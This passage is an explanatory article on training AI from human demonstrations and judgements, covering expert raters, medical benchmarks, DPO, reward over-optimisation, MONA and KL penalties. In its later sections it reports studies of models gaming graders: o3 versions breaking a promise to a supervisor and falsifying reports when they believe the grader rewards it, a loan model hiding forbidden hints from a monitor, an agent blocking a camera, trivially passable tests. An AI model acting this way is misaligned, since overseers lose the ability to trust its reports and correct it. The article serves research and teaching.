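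Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. The last column follows from his advice on how developers should select raters for that role.

| Question | Recommended role | Does the rater's skill count? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes, knowledge of the subject |
| Is this language offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | Not if the raters are a representative sample |
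| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers | Only skill at applying the designers' preferences |
| Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | Authority | No, the raters should represent the public |

A pharmacologist's verdict on the water tablet should outweigh the doctor's, and treating their disagreement as a difference in values would be a mistake. The psychiatrists' dispute about reminders is harder to classify. The psychiatrists could provide evidence about how patients react to being told that they are talking to an AI. If they still disagreed with that evidence in hand, their training would not entitle them to settle the rule for everyone. The company could then choose the rule and take responsibility for it, or ask a representative group of the public.

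Many rating tasks combine these questions. To answer "Is this reply harmful?", a rater must judge how likely an injury is, which takes medical knowledge, and how much risk is acceptable, which does not. Coyne therefore suggests separate ratings for separate questions, each from suitable people. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each rating gets. People with authority also need to understand what they are approving. For example, a public panel could accept a chatbot that recommends water tablets without asking about breathlessness, because nobody had told the panel that breathlessness can be a sign of a blood clot.

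## Experts who both write answers and grade them

The three psychiatrists graded responses but wrote none, so their scores cannot show whether they judge better than they write. Two medical benchmarks from OpenAI come closer to testing this, because doctors wrote answers as well as the criteria for grading them.

HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and it includes about 48,000 criteria that describe what a good reply should include or avoid. Doctors also wrote replies, either from scratch or by editing a model's, and GPT-4.1 checked the replies against the criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, unaided doctors scored lowest in the first tests, but doctors could improve replies from September 2024 models by editing them. Their edits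 no longer helped with the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

Those models were still far from perfect by the doctors' criteria, with o3 scoring 0.60 out of 1 on the whole benchmark. Doctors as a group could therefore describe faults that individual doctors did not fix. The replies doctors wrote from scratch fell behind the models first, followed by their edits, but doctors could still use the criteria to show where the models could improve.

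HealthBench Professional (April 2026) uses 525 conversations in which clinicians ask a chatbot for help with their work. Specialists wrote answers for comparison, with unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores out of 100:

| Who wrote the answers | Score on doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
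| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The doctors' score may mean that they recognise better answers than they write. They had time to look things up, so haste and forgotten facts cannot fully explain it. But the score could have other explanations that do not involve a lack of medical skill.

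### What else could explain the doctors' scores

Two equally good doctors may choose to mention different things. Suppose there are 20 useful points to make about a case, and both doctors know them all. One lists 10 as criteria. The other writes a short reply that makes 8 of the 20, chosen independently of the first doctor's list. On average, this reply meets 4 of the 10 criteria and scores 40 per cent, while a reply that makes 12 points scores 60 per cent. The benchmark adjusts scores for length, which reduces the advantage of saying more, but a model may fit more points into the same number of words.

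The format also favours models because, as OpenAI acknowledges, doctors do not normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. If a tenth of the marks depended on formatting and style, a doctor who ignored both could lose 10 points. That is more than GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the doctors, but less than the 15.3-point lead of the clinicians' version.

The AI grader is another possible source of error. For HealthBench, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated this check on 3,000 responses with 6,200 grades from doctors. It used macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on criteria that doctors marked as met and those they marked as not met, so the more common verdict does not dominate the score. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, close to OpenAI's figure of 0.709, while a grader that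 tossed a coin would score at most 0.5.

However, the responses in this check came from models, so we can't tell from it whether the grader treats a doctor's prose as fairly as a model's. AI judges often favour predictable text (see the section on familiar answers). But in OpenAI's later comparison, mentioned at the start, a panel of doctors also rated a model's answers above those written by other doctors.

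The choice of cases probably worked against the models. About a third came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the conversations its models found hardest by a factor of 3.5. Suppose a model scores 30 on hard conversations and 60 on the rest, while doctors score 44 on both. If over-representation raised the share of hard conversations from 10% to 35%, the model's lead would fall from 13 points to 5.5.

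Newer models have scored higher. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project for evaluating medical AI, ran HealthBench Professional on 22 models and analysed the ten that did best across its five benchmarks. All ten scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions, with median scores of 69.1 and 55.5. This pattern suggests that wording contributes to the models' success. But GPT-6 Astra scored 63.6 on clinical decisions, so wording is probably not the whole explanation. Breaking down the doctors' scores by the same categories would help show how much wording matters.

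An even better test would have each doctor write an answer and grade it some weeks later, unlabelled, among answers from other sources. If she then preferred another answer to her own, that would show directly that she can recognise a better answer than she can write. Existing benchmarks mostly compare one group of doctors with another, so differences of opinion between doctors look like limits of skill.

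Experts sometimes outperform models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. It described the best models as approaching the experts' quality, which implies that the experts were still ahead in October 2025. Models have improved a great deal since.

### Summaries, reference texts and driving

The same pattern had appeared in simpler tasks. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, trained models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the models' summaries to the human-written references, which were short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts and not the best that people could write.

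Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used some stronger references, including professional summaries of news articles, as well as product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers rated these texts and the outputs of four models from 1 to 5, and preferred the models' outputs. But the raters had not written the references, and their ratings may have partly reflected tone. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to sound either authoritative or unsure. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, but raters could also mark a careful professional down for sounding less certain than a model.

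Driving allows a cleaner comparison because the same people can do the task and judge it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, found that people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they thought was theirs, although they drove more aggressively than that. A car that copied their driving would therefore be more aggressive than they wanted.

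Most drivers could leave a larger gap or brake earlier if they chose, so limited skill is not the obvious explanation here. They may drive aggressively out of habit, misjudge how they drive, or want something different as passengers, when they cannot control the car. In the last case, their driving and their judgement are both accurate evidence of what they want, but in different situations.

### Why judging can be easier than doing

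One common explanation for these results is the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. Suppose someone wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once using only existing roads, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. Checking a proposed route means looking up 20 roads, but finding one could mean searching about 60 million billion possible routes. Some methods avoid trying every route, but most computer scientists believe that no method is fast for every large network.

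For tasks without a definite right answer, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measure the gap by letting a model choose among its own drafts. If $G$ is the average quality of one draft and $V^{(N)}$ the average quality of the draft that the model picks from $N$, then

$$\text{gap} = V^{(N)} - G$$

Suppose each draft independently has a one in ten chance of being good, and a good draft is worth 1 and any other draft 0. The average draft is then worth 0.1. A perfect judge choosing from ten drafts picks a good one whenever there is one, so the chosen draft is worth $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$ on average. A judge who picks at random gets 0.1 on average, so there is no gap between the chosen draft and the average one. If a judge always prefers a bad draft when one is available, the chosen draft is worth almost zero on average and the gap is negative.

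This measure would not capture how well the doctor in the swollen ankle example can judge answers. She never writes answer A, so she could not pick it from her own drafts, however well she judged them. Her judgement can help only once someone or something else has produced A. In RLHF, the language model supplies the candidate answers, which is one reason a rater's judgements can help a system write better answers than the rater could.

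### Why a separate reward model helps

A similar gap may affect how a network learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on the comparisons without the separate reward model of standard RLHF. It starts from the earlier result that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\lambda}$, and solves for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

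The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO adjusts the language model $\pi$ until this formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

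*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that DPO and the longer method, which trains a reward model first, should produce the same policy if training is perfect and the reward models can represent exactly the same rewards as the policies. A reward model cannot add information, since it learns only from the comparisons that DPO could use directly. In practice, however, the longer method usually gives better results.

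Swamy and colleagues reproduced this difference with small language models that summarised Reddit posts. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and DPO training procedure. In the longer method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model on that pair. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, however much of the data the researchers used. A round of this training also improved a model that had already been trained directly on the same comparisons.

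The researchers tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of extra generated examples made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that they helped by making training easier. Both methods used the same penalty for drift. An advantage remained when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, so reward models benefiting more from varied data could not be the whole explanation. Reward models might also handle unfamiliar text better, but that would not explain why they were more accurate on familiar text too.

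Swamy and colleagues hypothesise that the reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. In a maze, a few examples can show that it is good to reach the exit without going through walls, but learning the route directly requires examples of which way to turn in every part of the maze. They suggest that networks find simple reward functions with relatively little data, so reinforcement learning has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward function. With unlimited comparisons this advantage should disappear, because the data would determine the policy everywhere.

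The hypothesis predicts that a reward model will stop helping when judging is as complex as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and the reward model's advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point. They then scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of a reference summary's words appear in the same order. A judge needs the reference to apply this standard, and anyone who has the reference can copy it. The reward model gave no advantage here, although further direct training still raised the score slightly.

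### Ranking answers without being able to write them

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a language model does not have to learn to write good answers before it can rank them, so that cannot be why DPO does worse. Suppose that, compared with the reference model, training makes every correct answer ten times as likely relative to every wrong one. The DPO formula then gives each correct answer a reward $\lambda \ln 10$ higher than any wrong one, so the model ranks every such pair correctly. But if the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model would still do so only about once in 100 million. More generally, a model can give correct answers a reward lead of $\delta$ while its chance of writing one rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\lambda}$.

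The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles. They trained a billion-parameter language model to prefer valid cycles to invalid ones in descriptions of networks. On new networks, its probabilities ranked 99.3 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model built from the same language model. Yet the trained language model wrote no valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

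Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of such rankings to their dependence on wording. A language model's probabilities depend on the exact tokens in an answer, so raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. A separate reward model relies more on the network's internal representation, where answers with similar meanings can be close together. In their experiments, separate reward models did better on paraphrased or translated answers. On mathematics and code, which differed in subject from the training data, the language models' own probabilities did as well or better.

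This result is consistent with the idea that judging is easier than writing, since the model that ranked cycles is a clear example. But the result also suggests a different reason why reward models succeeded in the experiments by Swamy and colleagues. It could explain their ROUGE-L result too, because sensitivity to exact words does no harm when the score counts exact words. Better evidence for the original hypothesis is their finding that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, as we would expect if judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

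### Training a writer on its own judgements

Motwani and colleagues used the gap to improve a model's fiction without asking people to rate any stories during training. For each prompt, the model writes several stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. A story's reward under one criterion, such as whether it has a clear plot, is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

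$$R_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

Here $K$ is the number of stories, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$ and 0 otherwise. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

The researchers first checked that there was a gap. When a model picked the best of its own stories, GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a single draft more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

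Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from the trained smaller model and the other from its original version. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8 per cent of comparisons. Larger models gained more from training. According to an AI judge, a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat its original version 54.6 per cent of the time, while one with 14 billion won 75.2 per cent of the time.

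Judging was not reliable enough to support unlimited training. When the model trained on a single criterion, it kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, because it had learned to satisfy the judge in ways that made the stories worse. Adding new criteria delayed this decline, and the model trained with the full method was still improving after 1,000 steps. People also had to write the criteria, so the method still relied partly on human judgement.

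The method also raised a model's score on HealthBench by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for training on scores from a fixed list of criteria. The comparisons mattered less than in fiction. When the researchers replaced them with scores but still introduced criteria gradually, the gain was 13.4 per cent. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to score individually than the quality of a plot.

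### When grading is no easier than doing

The two-word summaries and the ROUGE-L test suggest that experts' grades may be no better than their answers in some situations. One is when a reply is very short and contains only the final answer. If a reply is just a drug dose, a doctor who doesn't know the right dose can neither write it nor grade it. A reply that also includes the calculation and its source is easier to check, so developers can sometimes make experts' grades better than their answers by asking for more than the final answer.

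Grading an answer can also be harder than writing one. A doctor can write a short, safe reply using only facts she is sure of, but to approve someone else's long reply she has to check claims she might never have made. If the reply contains 40 factual claims, one of them false, and she has time to check only ten chosen at random, she has a 75 per cent chance of missing the false one. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. They suggest that raters rely on qualities such as fluency because checking facts takes more effort.

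A grader may also know less about the case than the person who did the work. A doctor who has examined a patient can choose a dose that suits the patient's kidney function, but a colleague who sees only the written reply cannot tell whether the dose is right, even if she is the better doctor. Showing her the patient's notes would help more than training her to grade.

For some questions, even the best expert cannot recognise the best answer. In *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) raise an objection about medicine much like Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement. Developers often treat expert opinion and clinical guidelines as the truth about which treatments work, so a system that did better than the experts might go unnoticed. Kaul and Khurshid recommend training and testing models on records of what happened to patients after treatment.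 If those records showed that another treatment worked better than the guideline's, a doctor who graded by the guideline would mark down a reply that recommended the better treatment.

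## When copying people is safer than optimising their judgements

The doctor can recognise a better answer than she can write, which is the main argument for training on judgements. But this training searches for the output with the highest learned score, and it can reach outputs that no rater ever saw. A system that only copies people doesn't do this search.

Suppose a chatbot in training produces a fourth reply about the swollen ankle, answer D. It lists every warning sign in a confident tone, then tells the patient to stop taking all his tablets immediately. The doctor would value D at −10, but she has never rated anything like it. The reward model has learned to reward warning signs, so it gives D a score of 5, which is 3 more than it gives B, her usual reply. The reference model, which imitates the doctor, writes B in 88 of every 100 replies and D in one of every million.

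In RLHF, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, D gains a factor of $e^{15}$ (about 3.3 million) relative to B and becomes nearly four times as likely as B. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor is only about 400, and D stays below one reply in 2,000. The clone writes D once in a million replies. It has all the doctor's gaps in knowledge, but nearly everything it writes resembles something a doctor was willing to send.

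### How far a learned score can be trusted

Training too hard on a learned score is called reward over-optimisation. The classic measurement of it, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), is now dated because it used models of the GPT-3 generation. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and fitted smaller reward models to most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the score from the large one, which they called the gold score.

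They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. One method, best-of-$n$, writes $n$ drafts and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so a model at four times the optimal KL divergence has lost its whole gain. With reinforcement learning, this happens at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the optimal KL divergence. The learned score keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the loss. Gao and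 colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Simple random error in the reward model would not produce this fall. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the learned score. The errors must have been of another kind, such as ones that are worst on unusual outputs. Methods like DPO have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

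Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If the quality of possible answers varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain over the reference model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $n$ independent, normally distributed values is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, so it cannot support a better choice than the best of those. The permitted divergence limits the choice in a similar way, because picking the best of $n$ drafts uses about $\ln n$ nats, the unit of KL divergence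 with natural logarithms.

Developers should therefore let $K$ grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p$ stays the same, developers can justify raising $K$ by only about 4.6 nats when they collect a hundred times as many comparisons. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by roughly a quarter.

The theory assumes that the quality of one answer is independent of the quality of another, which is untrue of real text. Even so, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in tests where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. But in these tests, as in those of Gao and colleagues, the simulated rater was right by definition, so the results do not cover mistaken beliefs like the doctor's about water tablets.

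### Models that side with their grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning may also come to base its behaviour on what it predicts its grader will reward. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves identically to one that bases its behaviour on what helps users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models followed the grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then wrote in different styles, the difference showed whose preference the model followed. They also ran the test with the developer's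 leadership and with EU law in place of users.

Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations but smaller and less certain in the other two.

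In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look safer. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

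These results support copying only indirectly. The documents described an automated code grader, not a human one, and the experiment did not include a model trained only on demonstrations. But the cloning loss contains no score, so it does not directly reward a model for learning what a grader scores highly.

### Letting the overseer supply the foresight

Developers can also keep reinforcement learning but limit what it can discover. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way of doing this called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*). Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its effect on the total of all later rewards. MONA chooses the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

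$$r(s, a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s, a)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $r_{\text{approval}}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that will pay off later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. MONA gave the same rewards but did not use the reward for the program to train the test-writing step. The resulting model's programs scored lower on its own tests than the ordinarily trained model's did, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

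In the second task, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from the summaries alone. A monitor penalised any mention of a detail the model was not supposed to use. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at the detail without alerting the monitor. With MONA, it reached about the best score possible without using the detail.

The third task was a grid world in which an agent had to push a block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. The agent could collect two points instead of one by obstructing the camera's view with one block and then pushing both blocks in. Each step took 0.01 points off the score, so the second point was worth a detour of almost 100 steps. An agent trained with MONA did the task as intended, while agents trained to look further ahead were more likely to cheat. When the researchers made the approval less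 accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but with the right horizon it could still do well without cheating.

The approval worked because it was based on what an overseer could understand. When Farquhar and colleagues instead had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and based approval on the outcome, the hidden hints came back.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of giving approval by safety. Among the safest is to approve only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally. Suppose a doctor oversees a chatbot this way and cannot use the answer to "one leg or both?" She values the question at 5 and closing the conversation at 6, so the chatbot learns not to ask. By the fixed-values test her approval is policy-derived, which is deliberate here. She could instead judge how useful the question would be if the chatbot carried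 on. This is less restrictive, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to often be the right choice, since the chatbot can then use skills she lacks as long as she sees why the question might help.

The drawback is the ceiling on performance that Silver and Sutton describe for agents trained on human prejudgement. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Their experiments don't measure this drawback, because the strategy that MONA prevented was harmful in all three tasks.

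MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the user or hard-coding the expected test answers into a program. The agent still benefits from making its current step look better to the overseer than it is. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and keep MONA for much more capable ones.

### Staying close to an imitation

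RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model is already a compromise between copying and optimising. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned the result might depend on their settings.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail even when the people behind the demonstrations are completely trustworthy. The reference model only imitates them and gives some probability to things they would never do. If it gives one of these behaviours probability $q$, an optimiser can make that behaviour certain with a KL divergence of $-\ln q$ nats from the reference model. The doctor would never write answer D, but her clone writes it once in a million replies. A policy that always writes D is therefore only 13.8 nats from the clone, although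 its KL divergence from the doctor herself is infinite.

More demonstrations would help less than we might expect. When something happens that appears nowhere in the data, an ideal imitator must give some probability to the hypothesis that people behave normally until such an event and then do something different, because this fits the data perfectly. If the new behaviour is simple to describe, that probability is substantial, and the optimiser can exploit it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the optimiser can then switch to a policy that nearly maximises a flawed reward, and that the KL divergence from the imitator this adds, in nats, depends on how simple the reward and the event are, not directly on the number of demonstrations. More data helps only because the events still missing from it tend to be more complicated, and their complexity grows extremely slowly as data is added.

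The proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so the paper also reports an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher had a fixed KL divergence budget for each conversation.

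With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing either. With 10 nats, it did the same with moderate success. It used most of the budget in the first few turns, because after several silences the imitation predicts more silence, so a longer conversation gave no protection. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student.

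Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one plausible model of the doctor gives zero probability to her telling a patient to stop all his tablets, the imitator does too, and no budget allows that advice. With high probability, a policy within a given budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. When the plausible models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability. They had no practical way to build such an imitator, and they note that staying close to human behaviour could also limit what a very capable system achieves.

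### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

Standard RLHF uses demonstrations first and comparisons later. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward function $r_\theta$ to both kinds of data:

$$\max_\theta\ w\,L_{\text{demo}}(\pi_\theta) + L_{\text{comp}}(r_\theta)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ maximises the current reward minus a penalty for drift. The first term measures how well this policy predicts the demonstrations, the second measures how well the reward function predicts the comparisons, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Each round of training first improves the policy a little, then raises the reward for people's demonstrations, lowers it for the system's own recent outputs and adjusts the reward function to fit the comparisons.

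This defends against over-optimisation. If the system starts to write D, the reward for D falls because D appears in the system's outputs but not in the demonstrations. But the reward for A falls for the same reason, since the doctor never writes A. The earlier example of combined feedback had 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons. With that data, equal weights and no starting preference among the answers, the joint method writes A 34 per cent of the time, B 54 per cent and C 12 per cent. Its average value is 2.1, which is better than a clone's 1.76 but well below the 3 it would get by always writing A. The choice-set mistake described earlier causes this shortfall.

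The joint method is also steadier when comparisons are scarce. Li and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, standard RLHF adds two separately estimated rewards, while their method averages the demonstrations and comparisons, weighted by the amount of each. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations from the doctor but only four comparisons between B and C. If B wins three comparisons instead of one, its share rises from 71 to 96 per cent under standard RLHF, but only from 86 to 88 per cent under the joint method.

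In their experiments, the joint method did better than standard RLHF with language models of 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In a test on the smaller models, it also stayed closer to the starting model. In simulated robot tasks, standard RLHF failed to improve on a cloned policy, but the joint method did. The demonstrations there were better than anything in the comparisons. For one robot, the demonstrations had an average return of 11,635, compared with 9,434 for the preferred recordings and 7,226 for the others. When demonstrators are this good, copying them adds information that the comparisons lack. None of these tests included someone like the doctor. The robot demonstrations came from a well-trained program, and those for the smaller language models were answers that another model had written and raters had preferred.

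Combining types of feedback can also make results worse. Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 pieces of each type, and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained agents on the average of the six rewards. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, these agents matched those trained on the best single type. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, they did no better than the average for single types, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain reward models did not reliably fix this. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

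Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections tracked the true reward less closely than rewards learned from other types of feedback. But in a simulated humanoid, agents trained on rewards learned from demonstrations performed almost as well as the expert. In Ant, a four-legged robot, learned rewards tracked the true reward closely, yet agents trained on them performed poorly. A learned reward's accuracy on existing recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will perform when it optimises that reward.

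### What each choice costs

| Method | Data | Performance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying people | Complete examples from people who can do the task | Usually close to theirs | Repeats their mistakes, and guesses where they had information it lacks |
| Optimising a learned reward | Comparisons, with slowly diminishing returns | Can exceed the raters' own | Finds outputs that score well and are bad |
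| Optimising with a penalty for drift | Demonstrations and comparisons | Limited by the size of the penalty | Amplifies rare behaviour that the imitation failed to rule out |
| MONA | Approval for each step, from an overseer or a model of one | Limited by what the overseer can foresee | Tricks that take one step or mislead the overseer |
| Joint learning | Demonstrations and comparisons | Better than standard RLHF in Li and colleagues' tests | Marks down good answers that demonstrators never gave |

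The choice between copying and optimising depends on how bad the worst outputs are. A clone of the doctor scores 1.76 per reply on average. Suppose an optimised system writes A, worth 3, except in a share $q$ of conversations, where it writes a bad answer that the reward model rates highly. If the bad answer is worth 0, like C, optimising is better on average as long as $q$ is below 41 per cent. If it is worth −10, like D, the limit is 9.5 per cent. If it is worth −1,000, the limit is about one conversation in 800.

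Developers can't estimate $q$ from the learned score, because the bad answers get high scores. They have to ask people to check a sample of the system's outputs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is below one in 800, they would need about 2,400 conversations with no bad answers, and the checkers would have to be able to recognise bad answers.
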